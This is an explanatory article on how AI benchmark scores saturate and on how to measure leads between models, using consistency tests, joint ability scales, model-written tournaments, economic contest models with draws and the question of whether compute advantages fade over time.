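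If errors were independent, a model with 97.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did so far more often because its errors cluster on a few questions that it repeatedly gets wrong, so they affect fewer families than the same number of errors spread evenly. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right in six attempts, and the other half came from answers that varied between attempts.

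The two rows for Gemini 4 Carbon show that the apparent value of compute depends on the measure. The model used an average of 6,616 tokens of reasoning per question at the high setting, compared with 29 at the low setting. The extra reasoning made no difference to its chance of getting at least one answer right, but it added 4.7 points on a single try and 17.4 points when every answer had to be right. Most of the benefit came on text and symbols, with the consistency score rising by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only three on vision. Some models gained nothing from more reasoning. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, did about as well with 787 tokens as with 9,852.

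Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had failed, so these error rates do not describe everyday use. This selection probably did not distort the comparison much, because 16 of the 18 tested models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. Faulty questions are a bigger worry for any test of this kind. Even for simple tasks, the researchers discarded 115 of 251 families because of ambiguity, wrong answers or similar faults. In a later check, another AI model flagged only 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct, so the real ceiling is probably close to 100%. The best models were also more reliable than an unaided person on a single try. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, and reviewers attributed every miss to tester error.

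### Joining many tests on one scale

Researchers can also recover a lead by combining a saturated test with harder ones. Suppose an old model scored 73% on an easy test, a new model scored 73% on a hard test, and neither took the other's test. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. In the formula above, 88% means the model's ability is two units above the difficulty of the questions, and 12% means it is two units below. The hard test is therefore four units harder. Since the old and new models got the same score on their own tests, the new model is four units ahead.

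Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to a large collection of published results. Their model estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every AI model together, which puts results from different tests on one scale. Although the calculation used no data on dates or compute, estimated ability rose linearly over the years, while scores on any single benchmark would have flattened.

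*Messier* (2026), an independent collection of AI agents' results on many benchmarks, supports the ordering. It fitted Rasch's formula to its own data and compared the ranking with Epoch AI's index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method. The rank correlation for 74 models was 0.84, where 1 would mean the same order.

A joint scale still needs at least one test that the leaders have not solved. If two models get every question right on every test, the data only show that both are far above the difficulty of the questions. Errors in the answer key can also distort the scale. If the curve assumes that a perfect model scores 100%, but these errors cap the score at 94%, the calculation will treat the missing 6 points as a lack of ability.

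A single number can also hide leads in opposite directions. In Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored higher than GPT-6.1 Terra for consistency on mathematical and algorithmic questions (93.3% to 86.6%) but much lower on vision (47.9% to 71.4%). Which model leads overall depends on how many questions of each kind the combined scale includes.

### Letting the models set the questions

Unlike a fixed test, a test that models write for one another can get harder as the models improve. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament of this kind in *LivingArena*, with ten models and 3,600 rounds. In each round, one model used its opponent's earlier answers to write a question aimed at the opponent's weaknesses, and supplied the correct answer and a way to check it. Three other models acted as judges, and the opponent saw the question only if all three accepted it. The questioner lost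 a point if the question was rejected and could gain up to one point if the opponent got it wrong. The opponent earned a point for a correct answer.

The best models were still close to the ceiling at answering questions. Five of them got 96.0% to 98.6% of the accepted questions right. They differed much more at asking questions, as three of those five show.

| Model | Accuracy as answerer | Questions that exposed a failure | Questions that judges rejected | Elo rating for both roles |
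| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.6% | 23.1% | 9.7% | 1688 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 20.0% | 8.1% | 1656 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (preview) | 97.6% | 5.3% | 13.1% | 1551 |

GPT-5.5 led the DeepSeek model by only one percentage point in accuracy but by 137 Elo points overall. Much of the Elo lead comes from writing better questions, so it overstates GPT-5.5's advantage for someone who only wants correct answers.

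The questions exposed lasting weaknesses. Chen, Tu and colleagues used half of the games to identify subjects in which a model had failed, and the other half to test it again with new questions. When the same opponent wrote the new questions, models failed 31.4% of them in those subjects and 7.1% in other subjects. When a different opponent wrote them, models failed 18.3% and 3.6%.

Such a tournament still has a ceiling, although the ceiling can rise. A model has to write a question that it can answer and that the judges can verify, so questions too hard for the judges may never reach an opponent. If every model wrote only valid questions and answered all of its opponents' questions correctly, every game would end in a draw.

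### Does a flat curve show a limit on ability?

Models may still be improving when their scores on a test flatten, although people sometimes conclude that they have stopped. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, plots scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, against training compute. The fitted curve reaches 90% at about 10^25 calculations and levels off near 95%. Past 90%, the gain from each further tenfold increase in compute falls by a factor of about 3.6. Shukla concludes that scale alone will not lead to artificial general intelligence and that language models may have an intrinsic limit.

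Steady progress would produce the same pattern. Near the top of the S-shaped curve, each additional unit of ability divides the number of remaining errors by about 2.7. If every tenfold increase in compute added 1.28 units of ability, it would divide the errors by e^1.28, or about 3.6, and the gains in score would soon shrink by the same factor each time. A model that started at 90% would score 97.0%, then 99.1%, then 99.8%. The last step would add as much ability as the first but raise the score by less than one point.

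The 95% level is not evidence of a limit either. Shukla chose an S-shaped curve and anchored it to two models' scores, so the height at which it levels off depends partly on that choice. If real scores did stop near 95%, errors in the answer key could be the reason. MMLU's estimated error rate is high enough to cause a plateau at about that height, but MMLU-Pro has different questions and would need its own audit.

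Shukla is right that extra compute has little value to someone who only needs answers to questions like those in MMLU-Pro. But scores on harder tests kept rising. The best AI score at the Mathematical Olympiad rose from 35 to 42 within a year, and Epoch AI reports that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in 2026, solved 87% of the problems in the corrected main set of FrontierMath. These gains may not be due to compute alone, since newer systems also differ in how they are trained and how they reason. Ho and colleagues' joint ability scale, which has no maximum score, provides better evidence of the effect of compute. Fogelson and colleagues point out that ability on this scale correlates strongly with the logarithm of compute, so a tenfold increase in compute has tended to go with about the same gain in ability at different points on the scale, even where scores on older tests had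 flattened.

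## How do draws change who wins and how hard rivals compete?

After a draw, the rivals may split the prize, play again or leave it with whoever held it before. The rule affects who gets the prize and how much effort is worth making to win it. Economists study both effects with contest success functions that include a chance of a draw.

### Three formulas for draws

Economists mainly use three such functions, all extensions of Tullock's. In the versions below, his exponent is 1 and the two sides put in efforts x and y.

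The oldest comes from a 1979 model of patent races by the economist Glenn Loury. Blavatskyy (2010), in *Contest success function with the possibility of a draw*, later derived it from a set of axioms. The first side wins with probability

x/(s + x + y)

and the chance of a draw is s/(s + x + y), where s is a positive constant. Draws become rarer as total effort rises. That makes sense for a patent race, where more research by anyone makes it less likely that nobody succeeds.

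Jia (2012), in *Contests with the Probability of a Draw*, assumes that a side wins only if it outperforms the other by some minimum amount. Performance is a mixture of effort and luck. If the required gap is a ratio, the first side wins with probability

x/(x + cy)

where c is at least 1 and grows with the gap. This is the Rao–Kupper formula for tied votes, with effort in place of strength.

Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak (2019), in *Contests with draws*, raise Tullock's formula to a power k, which is at least 1:

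(x/(x + y))^k

If k is a whole number, this is the chance of winning k separate tasks, and the contest is a draw unless one side wins them all. Draws are most likely when both sides make equal effort, however large or small that effort is.

The table compares the three functions, with constants (s = 2, c = 3 and k = 2) chosen so that two sides draw half the time when each has an effort of 1. Each cell shows the first side's chances of winning, drawing and losing.

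| Efforts | Loury–Blavatskyy | Jia | Vesperoni–Yıldızparlak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 2 and 1 | 40%, 40%, 20% | 40%, 46%, 14% | 44%, 44%, 11% |
| 10 and 10 | 45%, 9%, 45% | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 20 and 10 | 63%, 6%, 31% | 40%, 46%, 14% | 44%, 44%, 11% |

In *An application of contest success functions for draws on European soccer*, Yildizparlak (2018) tested all three functions on 10,569 matches from seven leagues, using the market value of each line-up to measure effort. The Loury–Blavatskyy function fitted significantly worse than the other two, which did about equally well. In most leagues, teams of similar value drew more often than unequal ones, while the combined value of the two teams made no clear difference. Yildizparlak helped develop one of the two better-fitting functions, but the test did not favour it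 over the other, Jia's.

### Draws that become more common as both sides improve

None of these functions fits chess, where draws become more common as both players get stronger. When both sides put in more effort, draws become rarer under the Loury–Blavatskyy function and stay equally likely under the other two.

A more recent formula does have this property. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, extends Davidson's model of draws. Leaving out the advantage of playing White, a player of strength a beats one of strength b with probability

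a/(a + b + ν(ab)^((1 + β)/2))

and the chance of a draw is the last term of the denominator divided by the whole. If β is zero, this is Davidson's model. If β is positive, draws become more common when both players improve. The ratio of wins to losses is always a to b, so the extra draws leave the decided share alone.

Glickman first looked at 19,453 games from international tournaments between players rated within 200 points of each other. Draws were more common when the players' average rating was higher, even after allowing for the rating gap. Glickman then fitted the formula to 24,888 games from the US Open chess tournaments of 2006 to 2019 and estimated β at 0.12, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.14. At that value, two players rated 1500 draw 24% of their games, and two players rated about 1850 draw 28%. (The paper gives 49% for the stronger pair, but that figure does not follow from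 its own formula.)

Glickman's formula gives nearly the same results as the earlier model of two fallible players when errors are rare, if ν = 1, β = 1 and a player's strength is defined as the odds against its making a serious error. A player who errs in 5% of games, for example, has a strength of 19. The draw rate rises much faster with strength at β = 1 than it did in the US Open.

Draws may rise faster among engines too. Extrapolated to two engines rated 3700, the US Open estimate predicts 59% draws, but Stockfish 14 drew 84% of its games against a copy of itself with twice the time. The comparison is rough because human and engine ratings are on different scales, and 3700 is far beyond the range of the data. Glickman also suggests a curve might describe the relationship better than a constant β.

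### A contest with two tasks

Suppose an employer compares two candidates for promotion on two tasks, and promotes a candidate only if they do better on both. One candidate puts in twice as much effort as the other and so wins each task with probability 2/3. If the two results are independent, the harder worker wins both tasks with probability 4/9 and loses both with probability 1/9. The remaining probability, 4/9, is that each candidate wins one task and the contest is a draw.

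Adding a second task does not change the win margin, which is 2/3 - 1/3 = 1/3 with one task and 4/9 - 1/9 = 1/3 with two. This holds for any level of effort, because a side that wins each task with probability p has a margin of p² - (1 - p)² = 2p - 1 over two tasks, the same as over one. The Elo gap also stays at 120 points.

The decided share, however, rises from 67% to 80%. Draws have replaced a third of the stronger side's wins but two thirds of its losses. If the candidates repeat both tasks until one of them wins both, the stronger side therefore gets the promotion 80% of the time, after an average of 1.8 rounds. Its chance is

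x²/(x² + y²)

which is Tullock's function with an exponent of 2 instead of 1. Draws combined with replay make this contest more decisive than a contest with no draws at all.

Replay has this effect only when draws replace a larger fraction of the weaker side's wins than of the stronger side's. In Jia's function with c = 3, the stronger side would win 74% of the time with replay. In the Loury–Blavatskyy function, draws replace the same proportion of each side's wins, so replaying them restores the stronger side's original 2/3 chance of winning.

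### What happens after a draw

The rule for handling draws can matter more than the gap in effort. The next table applies different rules to the same two-task contest, in which one side still puts in twice as much effort as the other.

| Rule after a draw | Stronger side gets the prize | Weaker side gets the prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody gets it | 44% | 11% |
| A coin toss decides | 67% | 33% |
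| One more task decides | 74% | 26% |
| Repeat both tasks until someone wins both | 80% | 20% |
| The stronger side already holds it and keeps it | 89% | 11% |
| The weaker side already holds it and keeps it | 44% | 56% |

Splitting the prize equally gives each side the same average share as tossing a coin for it, without the risk. *Contests with Ties* (Cohen and Sela, 2007) gives the example of a Nobel prize shared by several people.

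*Optimal tie-breaking rules* notes that a boxing champion usually keeps the title after a draw. Similarly, a war without a winner may leave both sides in the bargaining position they had before it. Such rules favour the holder, and in the two-task contest a challenger needs 2.4 times the holder's effort to have an even chance of winning the prize. In chess, the holder's advantage can be much larger. If a champion makes a serious error in 5% of games, the error model implies that even a perfect challenger would have only a 5% chance of winning the title in a single game.

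Tie-breaks can also depend on something unrelated to the contest. Until 2016, weightlifting awarded ties to the lighter athlete. Australia and South Africa tied their semi-final in the 1999 Cricket World Cup, and Australia advanced because it had beaten South Africa earlier in the tournament.

### How hard do equal rivals compete?

So far the rivals' efforts have been fixed, but people decide how hard to try partly by what they expect to gain. Economists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of efforts at which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

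Let the prize be worth 1 and each unit of effort cost 1, and let a draw be worth δ to each side. In the Vesperoni–Yıldızparlak function, the first side's payoff is

p^k + δd - x

where p = x/(x + y) and d is the draw rate. When the efforts are equal, p is 1/2, and a small increase in x raises p at the rate y/(x + y)² = 1/(4x). It raises p^k at k(1/2)^(k-1) times that rate. The draw rate is at its maximum, so a very small change in effort has practically no effect on it. In equilibrium, the gain from a little more effort equals its cost:

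k × (1/2)^(k-1) × 1/(4x) = 1

Solving for x gives each side's effort:

x = k/2^(k+1)

With one task, each side puts in an effort of 0.25. With two, effort stays at 0.25, even though half the contests now end in draws. Effort has two chances to matter, but winning one task helps only if the same side wins the other, which happens half the time, so the two effects cancel out. With three tasks, effort has three chances to matter, but winning one helps only if the same side wins the other two, which happens a quarter of the time, so effort falls to 3/16, or about 0.19.

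Effort is slightly higher for k between 1 and 2, peaking at 0.265 when k = 1.44. A fractional k can describe contests such as soccer matches, where a team with more of the ball wins disproportionately often, though it does not correspond to a number of tasks. Yildizparlak estimated values close to 1.44 for the European leagues and had no clear explanation for why they were so near the value where effort peaks.

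The value of a draw, δ, does not appear in the formula for effort. If one of two equal rivals in the two-task contest increases its effort by 10%, its chance of winning rises from 25% to 27.4%, while the draw rate falls only from 50% to 49.9%. Almost all the new wins replace losses, so making draws more valuable gives neither rival a reason to change its effort.

Draws still affect what the rivals earn. If a draw is worth nothing in the two-task contest, each side spends 25% of the prize's value for a 25% chance of winning it, and gains nothing on average. If a draw is worth half the prize, each side gains 25% of the prize's value on average. With three tasks and a worthless draw, each side would spend 19% of the prize's value for a one-in-eight chance of winning, and would do better to stay out. The three-task equilibrium exists only if a draw is worth more than 1/12 of the prize.

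Replay has a much larger effect on effort. If the sides choose their effort once, before the first round, and then repeat the two tasks until someone wins both, the exponent in Tullock's function doubles. Each side's equilibrium effort also doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5 of the prize's value, so their combined effort equals the full value of the prize. This would apply to a chess program that developers build once and then enter in a long match.

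### When the rivals are unequal

When one side puts in more effort than the other, the value of a draw affects how hard each side competes. Extra effort by the stronger side makes a draw less likely, while extra effort by the weaker side makes one more likely. A more valuable draw therefore gives the stronger side a reason to reduce its effort and the weaker side a reason to increase its own, if it has the resources.

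Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak consider a contest in which one side has reached the limit of its resources. They show that making a draw more valuable reduces total effort, because the richer side eases off and the poorer side cannot put in any more. They suggest this may explain why soccer leagues, which used to award two points for a win and one for a draw, began to award three points for a win in the 1980s. That change reduced the value of a draw from a half to a third of a win's value.

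With the two-task function, for example, if the poorer team can exert an effort of at most 0.1, the richer team's best effort is 0.216 when a draw is worth half a win. It rises to 0.237, about 10% higher, when a draw is worth a third of a win. The poorer team exerts the full 0.1 in both cases.

Rivals may also be unequal because one has more to gain. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* proves that in a broad class of contests, including those with Jia's function, both sides work hardest if the organiser promises to award draws to the weaker side. The table below applies its formulas to two rivals who value the prize at 2 and 1, using Jia's function with c = 3. The rival who values it more always puts in twice the effort of the other, so 46% of contests end in draws.

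| Who gets the prize after a draw | Total effort | Stronger side's chance of the prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weaker side | 0.72 | 40% |
| The winner of a coin toss | 0.54 | 63% |
| The stronger side | 0.37 | 86% |
| No draws possible (c = 1) | 0.67 | 67% |

If the weaker side gets the prize after a draw, both sides have good reason to try, because the stronger side has to win outright and the weaker side only needs a draw. If the stronger side gets the prize after a draw, the weaker side has little hope and the stronger side can relax. An organiser who wants the most effort should therefore award the prize to the weaker side after a draw. That rule is a poor way to find the stronger side, though, because the weaker side would end up with the prize 60% of the time.

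In the Loury–Blavatskyy function, promising one side the prize after a draw amounts to giving it a head start. That side's chance of getting the prize becomes (x + s)/(s + x + y), as if it had already exerted effort s. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, derives a general family of such functions and describes them as a two-stage choice in which the second stage picks a winner if the first does not.

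A head start can increase total effort even between equal rivals. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* gives an example where a side's chances depend on the square root of its effort. If the prize is worth 4 to each side and a coin toss after the contest settles any draw, each side puts in 0.25. If the organiser instead tosses the coin before the contest and announces who will get the prize if there is a draw, the favoured side cuts its effort to 0.11 and the other raises its to 0.44. Total effort rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and both sides had the same chance of winning the toss.

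### Why other models find that draws reduce effort

Most economists who have studied the Loury–Blavatskyy function find that draws make equal rivals try less hard. Each side's equilibrium effort is 0.25 when draws are impossible. With s = 0.1, it falls to 0.243 if a draw is worth nothing and to 0.20 if a draw is worth half the prize. Extra effort makes draws less likely in this function, even between equal rivals, and each side loses more from that when a draw is worth more.

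In Jia's function, the equilibrium effort of two equal rivals is c/(1 + c)² for a prize of 1. As in the two-task contest, the value of a draw does not affect effort, because draws are most common when efforts are equal. But with c = 3, which makes half the contests draws, effort is 0.19, compared with 0.25 without draws. A little more effort turns a draw into a win only if a side was just short of the lead it needed. Equal rivals are more often nearly level than that far apart, so extra effort changes fewer results than it would if any lead were enough.

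The error model of chess leads to the opposite conclusion from the Loury–Blavatskyy function. Suppose two engines each make a serious error in 5% of their games, and the developers of one engine reduce its rate to 4%. Its chance of winning rises only from 4.75% to 4.80%, because it can win only when its opponent errs. Its chance of losing falls from 4.75% to 3.80%. The value of the improvement depends almost entirely on the value of a draw. The improvement is worth 0.05% of the prize if a draw is worth nothing, 0.5% if a draw is worth half the prize, and 0.95% if a draw is as good as a win.

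When engines rarely err, making draws more valuable thus gives competitors more reason to invest. That incentive would be especially strong for a champion who keeps the title after a draw, but a challenger who gains nothing from a draw has little reason to improve.

These models differ in how effort affects the draw rate. Extra effort by one of two equal rivals lowers the draw rate in a patent race like Loury's, leaves it almost unchanged in the two-task contest, and raises it in a game where players draw by avoiding mistakes.

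### Who wins a long match?

When many games are drawn, luck can decide a short match, but a long enough match can still show which side is stronger. In the error model, two engines with 100 and 1,000 units of compute draw 94% of their games. The stronger engine wins 4.9% and loses 1.5%, so its expected score is only 51.7%.

If the two engines play until one wins a game, the match lasts about 16 games on average. Half of such matches end within 11 games, but 5% last more than 45. The stronger engine wins the match 77% of the time.

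Over a match of 100 games, the stronger engine can expect about five wins and one or two losses. It finishes ahead 88% of the time, level 6% of the time and behind 5% of the time. The weaker engine has a much better chance in a match that ends with the first win, because one lucky game is enough.

When the engines have 10,000 and 100,000 units of compute, still a tenfold gap, they draw 99.3% of their games. The first win takes about 150 games on average. A 100-game match has a 52% chance of being all draws, and the stronger engine finishes ahead only 35% of the time. Because decisive games are a tenth as common as before, the match would have to last roughly 1,000 games to restore the stronger engine's earlier chance of about 88%.

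These calculations assume that game results are independent, so they would not hold for engines that kept repeating the same drawn game.

Repeated rounds can also affect effort, depending on when the rivals choose it. Cohen and Sela study contests in which two equal rivals choose a new effort each round and the higher effort always wins, so they tie only if their efforts are identical. Possible further rounds do not change how hard the rivals try in the current one, so an organiser who wants the most effort should let them continue until somebody wins. In the two-task contest, by contrast, replay doubled effort because a single investment counted in every round.

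### When only rank matters

Some rewards go to whoever comes first, however small the lead. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever AI model performs best on some measure. Even if the leading models converge in performance, the one with slightly more compute may always be slightly ahead and win every contract.

They add that chance often affects the ranking, and a developer then has to consider its probability of coming first. That probability depends heavily on the length of the contest. In the match between engines with 100 and 1,000 units of compute, the stronger engine's win margin is 3.4 percentage points in a single game. If the title goes to whoever leads after 100 games, the margin rises to 83 points, and after 1,000 games the stronger engine is almost certain to lead.

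If the higher effort always wins, however small the margin, economists call the contest an all-pay auction, because both sides pay for their effort and only one gets the prize. Neither side can settle on a predictable effort, since the other would put in slightly more. In Cohen and Sela's version, where efforts are whole numbers and the prize is worth 10, the rivals choose each effort from 0 to 9 equally often. They spend an average of 4.5 each, or 9 in total, almost the value of the prize. In a Tullock contest with an exponent of 1, they would spend 5 in total.

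The value of a tie does not affect this equilibrium as long as each side gets less than half the prize. If each gets exactly half, as in chess, the contest can have several equilibria, so the organiser cannot be sure how hard the rivals will try. Cohen and Sela therefore recommend giving each side no more than a third of the prize for a tie, as soccer leagues do by awarding one point for a draw and three for a win.

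An organiser can weaken the incentive to get slightly ahead by counting close results as ties. Cohen and Sela find that if a coin toss decides the winner when efforts are equal or one unit apart, there is an equilibrium in which rivals choose only even effort levels from 0 to 8. Their average effort falls from 4.5 to 4 because a lead of one unit no longer secures the prize.

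## Does a lead in compute fade in the long run?

Developers of language models buy more compute every year, and they get more from each purchase because hardware and training methods improve. The richest developers' budgets grow fastest, so their lead in compute widens. Two papers from overlapping groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examine whether their lead in performance must also widen. The 2025 paper argues that this lead eventually shrinks, while the 2026 paper finds that the result depends on how performance is measured.

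### A growing budget against a fixed one

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two developers who both start by training a model for $1,000. One keeps to that budget, and the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much calculation per dollar, and better algorithms make each calculation worth 2.8 times as much. "Effective compute" therefore grows 3.92-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8) for the developer with the fixed budget and 14-fold for the other.

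Their measure of performance is loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token of human text. They use a published estimate of how loss L falls with compute C:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(-0.155)

Human text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7. The other term is the excess loss, which falls by 30% with every tenfold increase in compute. If C₀ is the effective compute both developers start with, the difference in loss after t years is

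1070 × [(3.92^t × C₀)^(-0.155) - (14^t × C₀)^(-0.155)]

With C₀ at 10^20 calculations, which is what Gundlach and colleagues assume $1,000 would buy, the equation gives these results:

| Years | Ratio of compute | Excess loss, fixed budget | Excess loss, growing budget | Difference | Ratio of excess losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
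| 3.3 | 70 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 52 |

The developer with the growing budget cuts its excess loss by 34% a year, and the other cuts its own by 19%. Since they start level, the larger cut opens a gap. But 34% of a small number is less than 19% of a much larger one, so once the richer developer has little excess loss left, the poorer one gains on it. The turning point comes when the richer developer's excess loss has fallen to about 52% of the other's. Setting the derivative of the difference to zero gives the date:

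t = ln(ln 14/ln 3.92)/(0.155 × ln 3.57) = 0.658/0.197 = 3.3 years

The starting budget does not appear in this formula, so two developers who both began with a million dollars would also be furthest apart after 3.3 years. The exponent does affect the timing, and using an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155 moves the peak to about nine years.

The ratio of excess losses, in the last column of the table, keeps rising. After 20 years the difference in loss is negligible, but the fixed-budget model has 52 times as much excess loss. Similarly, two models can get nearly the same score on a nearly solved test even if one makes many times more errors. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much human text an ideal observer, who sees the probability each model gives every token, would need to tell which model predicts better. For 95% confidence, the observer needs about 2.65 divided by the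 difference in loss. That is 13 tokens when the difference is at its peak and 220 after 20 years, which is still less than a page. A tiny difference in loss therefore doesn't make two models indistinguishable, though ordinary readers are far from ideal observers.

Convergence comes sooner for people who only run models that others have trained. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the size of model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold a year. In their scaling rule, training compute rises with the square of model size, so the effective training compute behind the largest model that budget can run grows about 230-fold a year (9² × 2.8), compared with 14-fold at the frontier. Users can therefore soon afford to run the best model. This assumes that its developer lets people run it and that it doesn't need ever longer reasoning to give its best answers.

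Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence. Among models listed by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, those costing 50 cents to $1 per million tokens quickly approached the performance of the best models at any price. Evidence about training budgets is weaker, because developers seldom publish their compute. They used the number of parameters as a rough substitute for compute, which limited them to open-weight models, and found that the gap had stayed constant or widened. Their equation predicts that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters will peak around 2027, which is consistent with a gap that had not narrowed by 2025. However, the largest gap in MMLU-Pro scores came in 2023 and 2024, which does not fit the path they predicted.

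### Which measures converge?

Fogelson and colleagues extend the argument from loss to any measure of performance. They suppose that one developer's effective compute grows by a factor a each year and the other's by a larger factor b, and that performance P changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute grows. A measure converges if the difference

P(b^t × C₀) - P(a^t × C₀)

shrinks to zero as t grows, for every choice of a, b and C₀. They call such measures "meek", and measures that preserve a lead "mighty".

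On any performance measure with a maximum, the gap between a richer and a poorer developer eventually shrinks towards zero. As compute grows without limit, performance rises towards some highest value M. The richer developer gets close to M first, but the poorer one later reaches the same levels of compute and gets just as close. This holds however fast the richer developer's compute grows.

Measures without a maximum are harder to classify, because a lead can keep growing on some and level off on others. In the example above, the richer developer's lead in compute grows by 0.55 orders of magnitude a year, so its lead grows forever on a measure that gains a fixed amount from each tenfold increase in compute. On a measure that follows the logarithm of that logarithm, log log C, the lead levels off. The logarithms of the two developers' compute grow in proportion to ln 14 and ln 3.92, so their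 ratio settles at 1.93, and the difference between their log logs settles at ln 1.93, or 0.66.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that an unbounded measure converges if and only if it grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C)/log log C shrinks to zero.

| How the measure grows with compute | Example | Lead in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Towards a maximum | Percent correct | Shrinks to zero |
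| More slowly than log log C | Square root of log log C | Shrinks to zero |
| Like log log C | log log C itself | Settles at a constant |
| Like log C | Ho and colleagues' joint ability scale | Grows by a similar amount each year |
| Like a power of C | Length of task a model can complete | Grows exponentially |

The result for unbounded measures also requires that the gain in performance per unit of log log C eventually either only rises or only falls. Squaring compute adds a fixed amount to log log C. This condition excludes a measure that stays flat for a long time, jumps by one point, and repeats the pattern at ever longer intervals. Such a measure would grow more slowly than log log C on average, but a one-point gap would reopen whenever the developer with more compute had reached a jump and the other had not.

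In practice, almost any useful measure without a maximum will preserve a lead, because log log C hardly grows. Increasing compute from 10^20 calculations to 10^40 adds only 0.69 to it. The classification also stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, although convergence takes longer.

### Small errors over many steps

Whether a lead fades can depend on how the same capability is measured. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right each time. That success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a cheaper agent will eventually do almost as well as a more expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will keep noticing the difference between the two agents.

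The two models in the earlier example of a nearly solved test answered 98.2% and 99.3% of questions correctly. If these were their chances of getting each step of a longer task right, their error rates per step would be 1.8% and 0.67%. If steps are independent and any error ruins the task, a model's chance of completing n steps is its step accuracy raised to the power n.

| Steps | Success with 1.8% errors | Success with 0.67% errors | Difference |
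| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1 point |
| 10 | 83% | 93% | 10 points |
| 100 | 16% | 51% | 35 points |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 0.1% | 0.1 points |

Success at any fixed number of steps is a bounded measure, so even the 35-point difference would disappear if both models kept improving. The number of steps a model can complete has no such limit. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive a formula for the length H at which a model with step accuracy p succeeds with probability s:

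H = ln(s)/ln(p)

The two models can complete tasks of 38 and 103 steps with a 50% chance of success. When errors are rare, this length, H, is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so dividing the error rate by 2.7 makes the feasible task 2.7 times as long. Steady growth in task length therefore looks like a slowdown in step accuracy. For the length to double from one step to two, four and then eight, accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84% and then 92%, and each gain is smaller than the last.

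Real models do not make errors at a constant rate. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without an error. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall to 50%.

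Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation history, the models, including larger ones, made more errors on later turns. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. The researchers also tested how many numbers reasoning models could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. If errors were independent, those lengths would imply step accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. A test of single steps would therefore show little difference between the three models, even though GPT-5's limit was about 18 times Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

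The formula also leaves out self-correction. An agent can run its program, see an error message and fix the fault, so only the errors it misses count as failures.

### Task length in METR's tests

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the method in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR set 228 tasks, timed skilled people on most of them and used experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. It then had each AI model attempt the tasks several times and fitted a curve relating the model's success rate to the time a person needs. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. For GPT-4, this was about four minutes.

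Fogelson and colleagues used METR's figures to compare a frontier developer with one whose budget stayed fixed after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Both developers start with a time horizon of about six minutes. They assumed that the frontier time horizon doubles every seven months and that the fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed. They calculated the 55% from growth rates similar to those in the 2025 paper. The table gives the results of their formulas for both kinds of measure.

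| Years after March 2023 | Time horizon, frontier | Time horizon, fixed budget | Success on four-hour tasks (frontier, fixed budget) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 47%, 18% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87%, 41% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9%, 92% |

After ten years the frontier model can complete tasks about 200 times as long, but the two are only eight points apart on four-hour tasks. The gap peaks later and at a higher level for longer tasks. It reaches 34 points in late 2026 for one-hour tasks, 47 points around the start of 2028 for four-hour tasks, and 74 points in late 2031 for tasks that take a person a month of full-time work. A customer whose tasks stay the same will see the lead disappear, but customers with longer tasks will still care about it.

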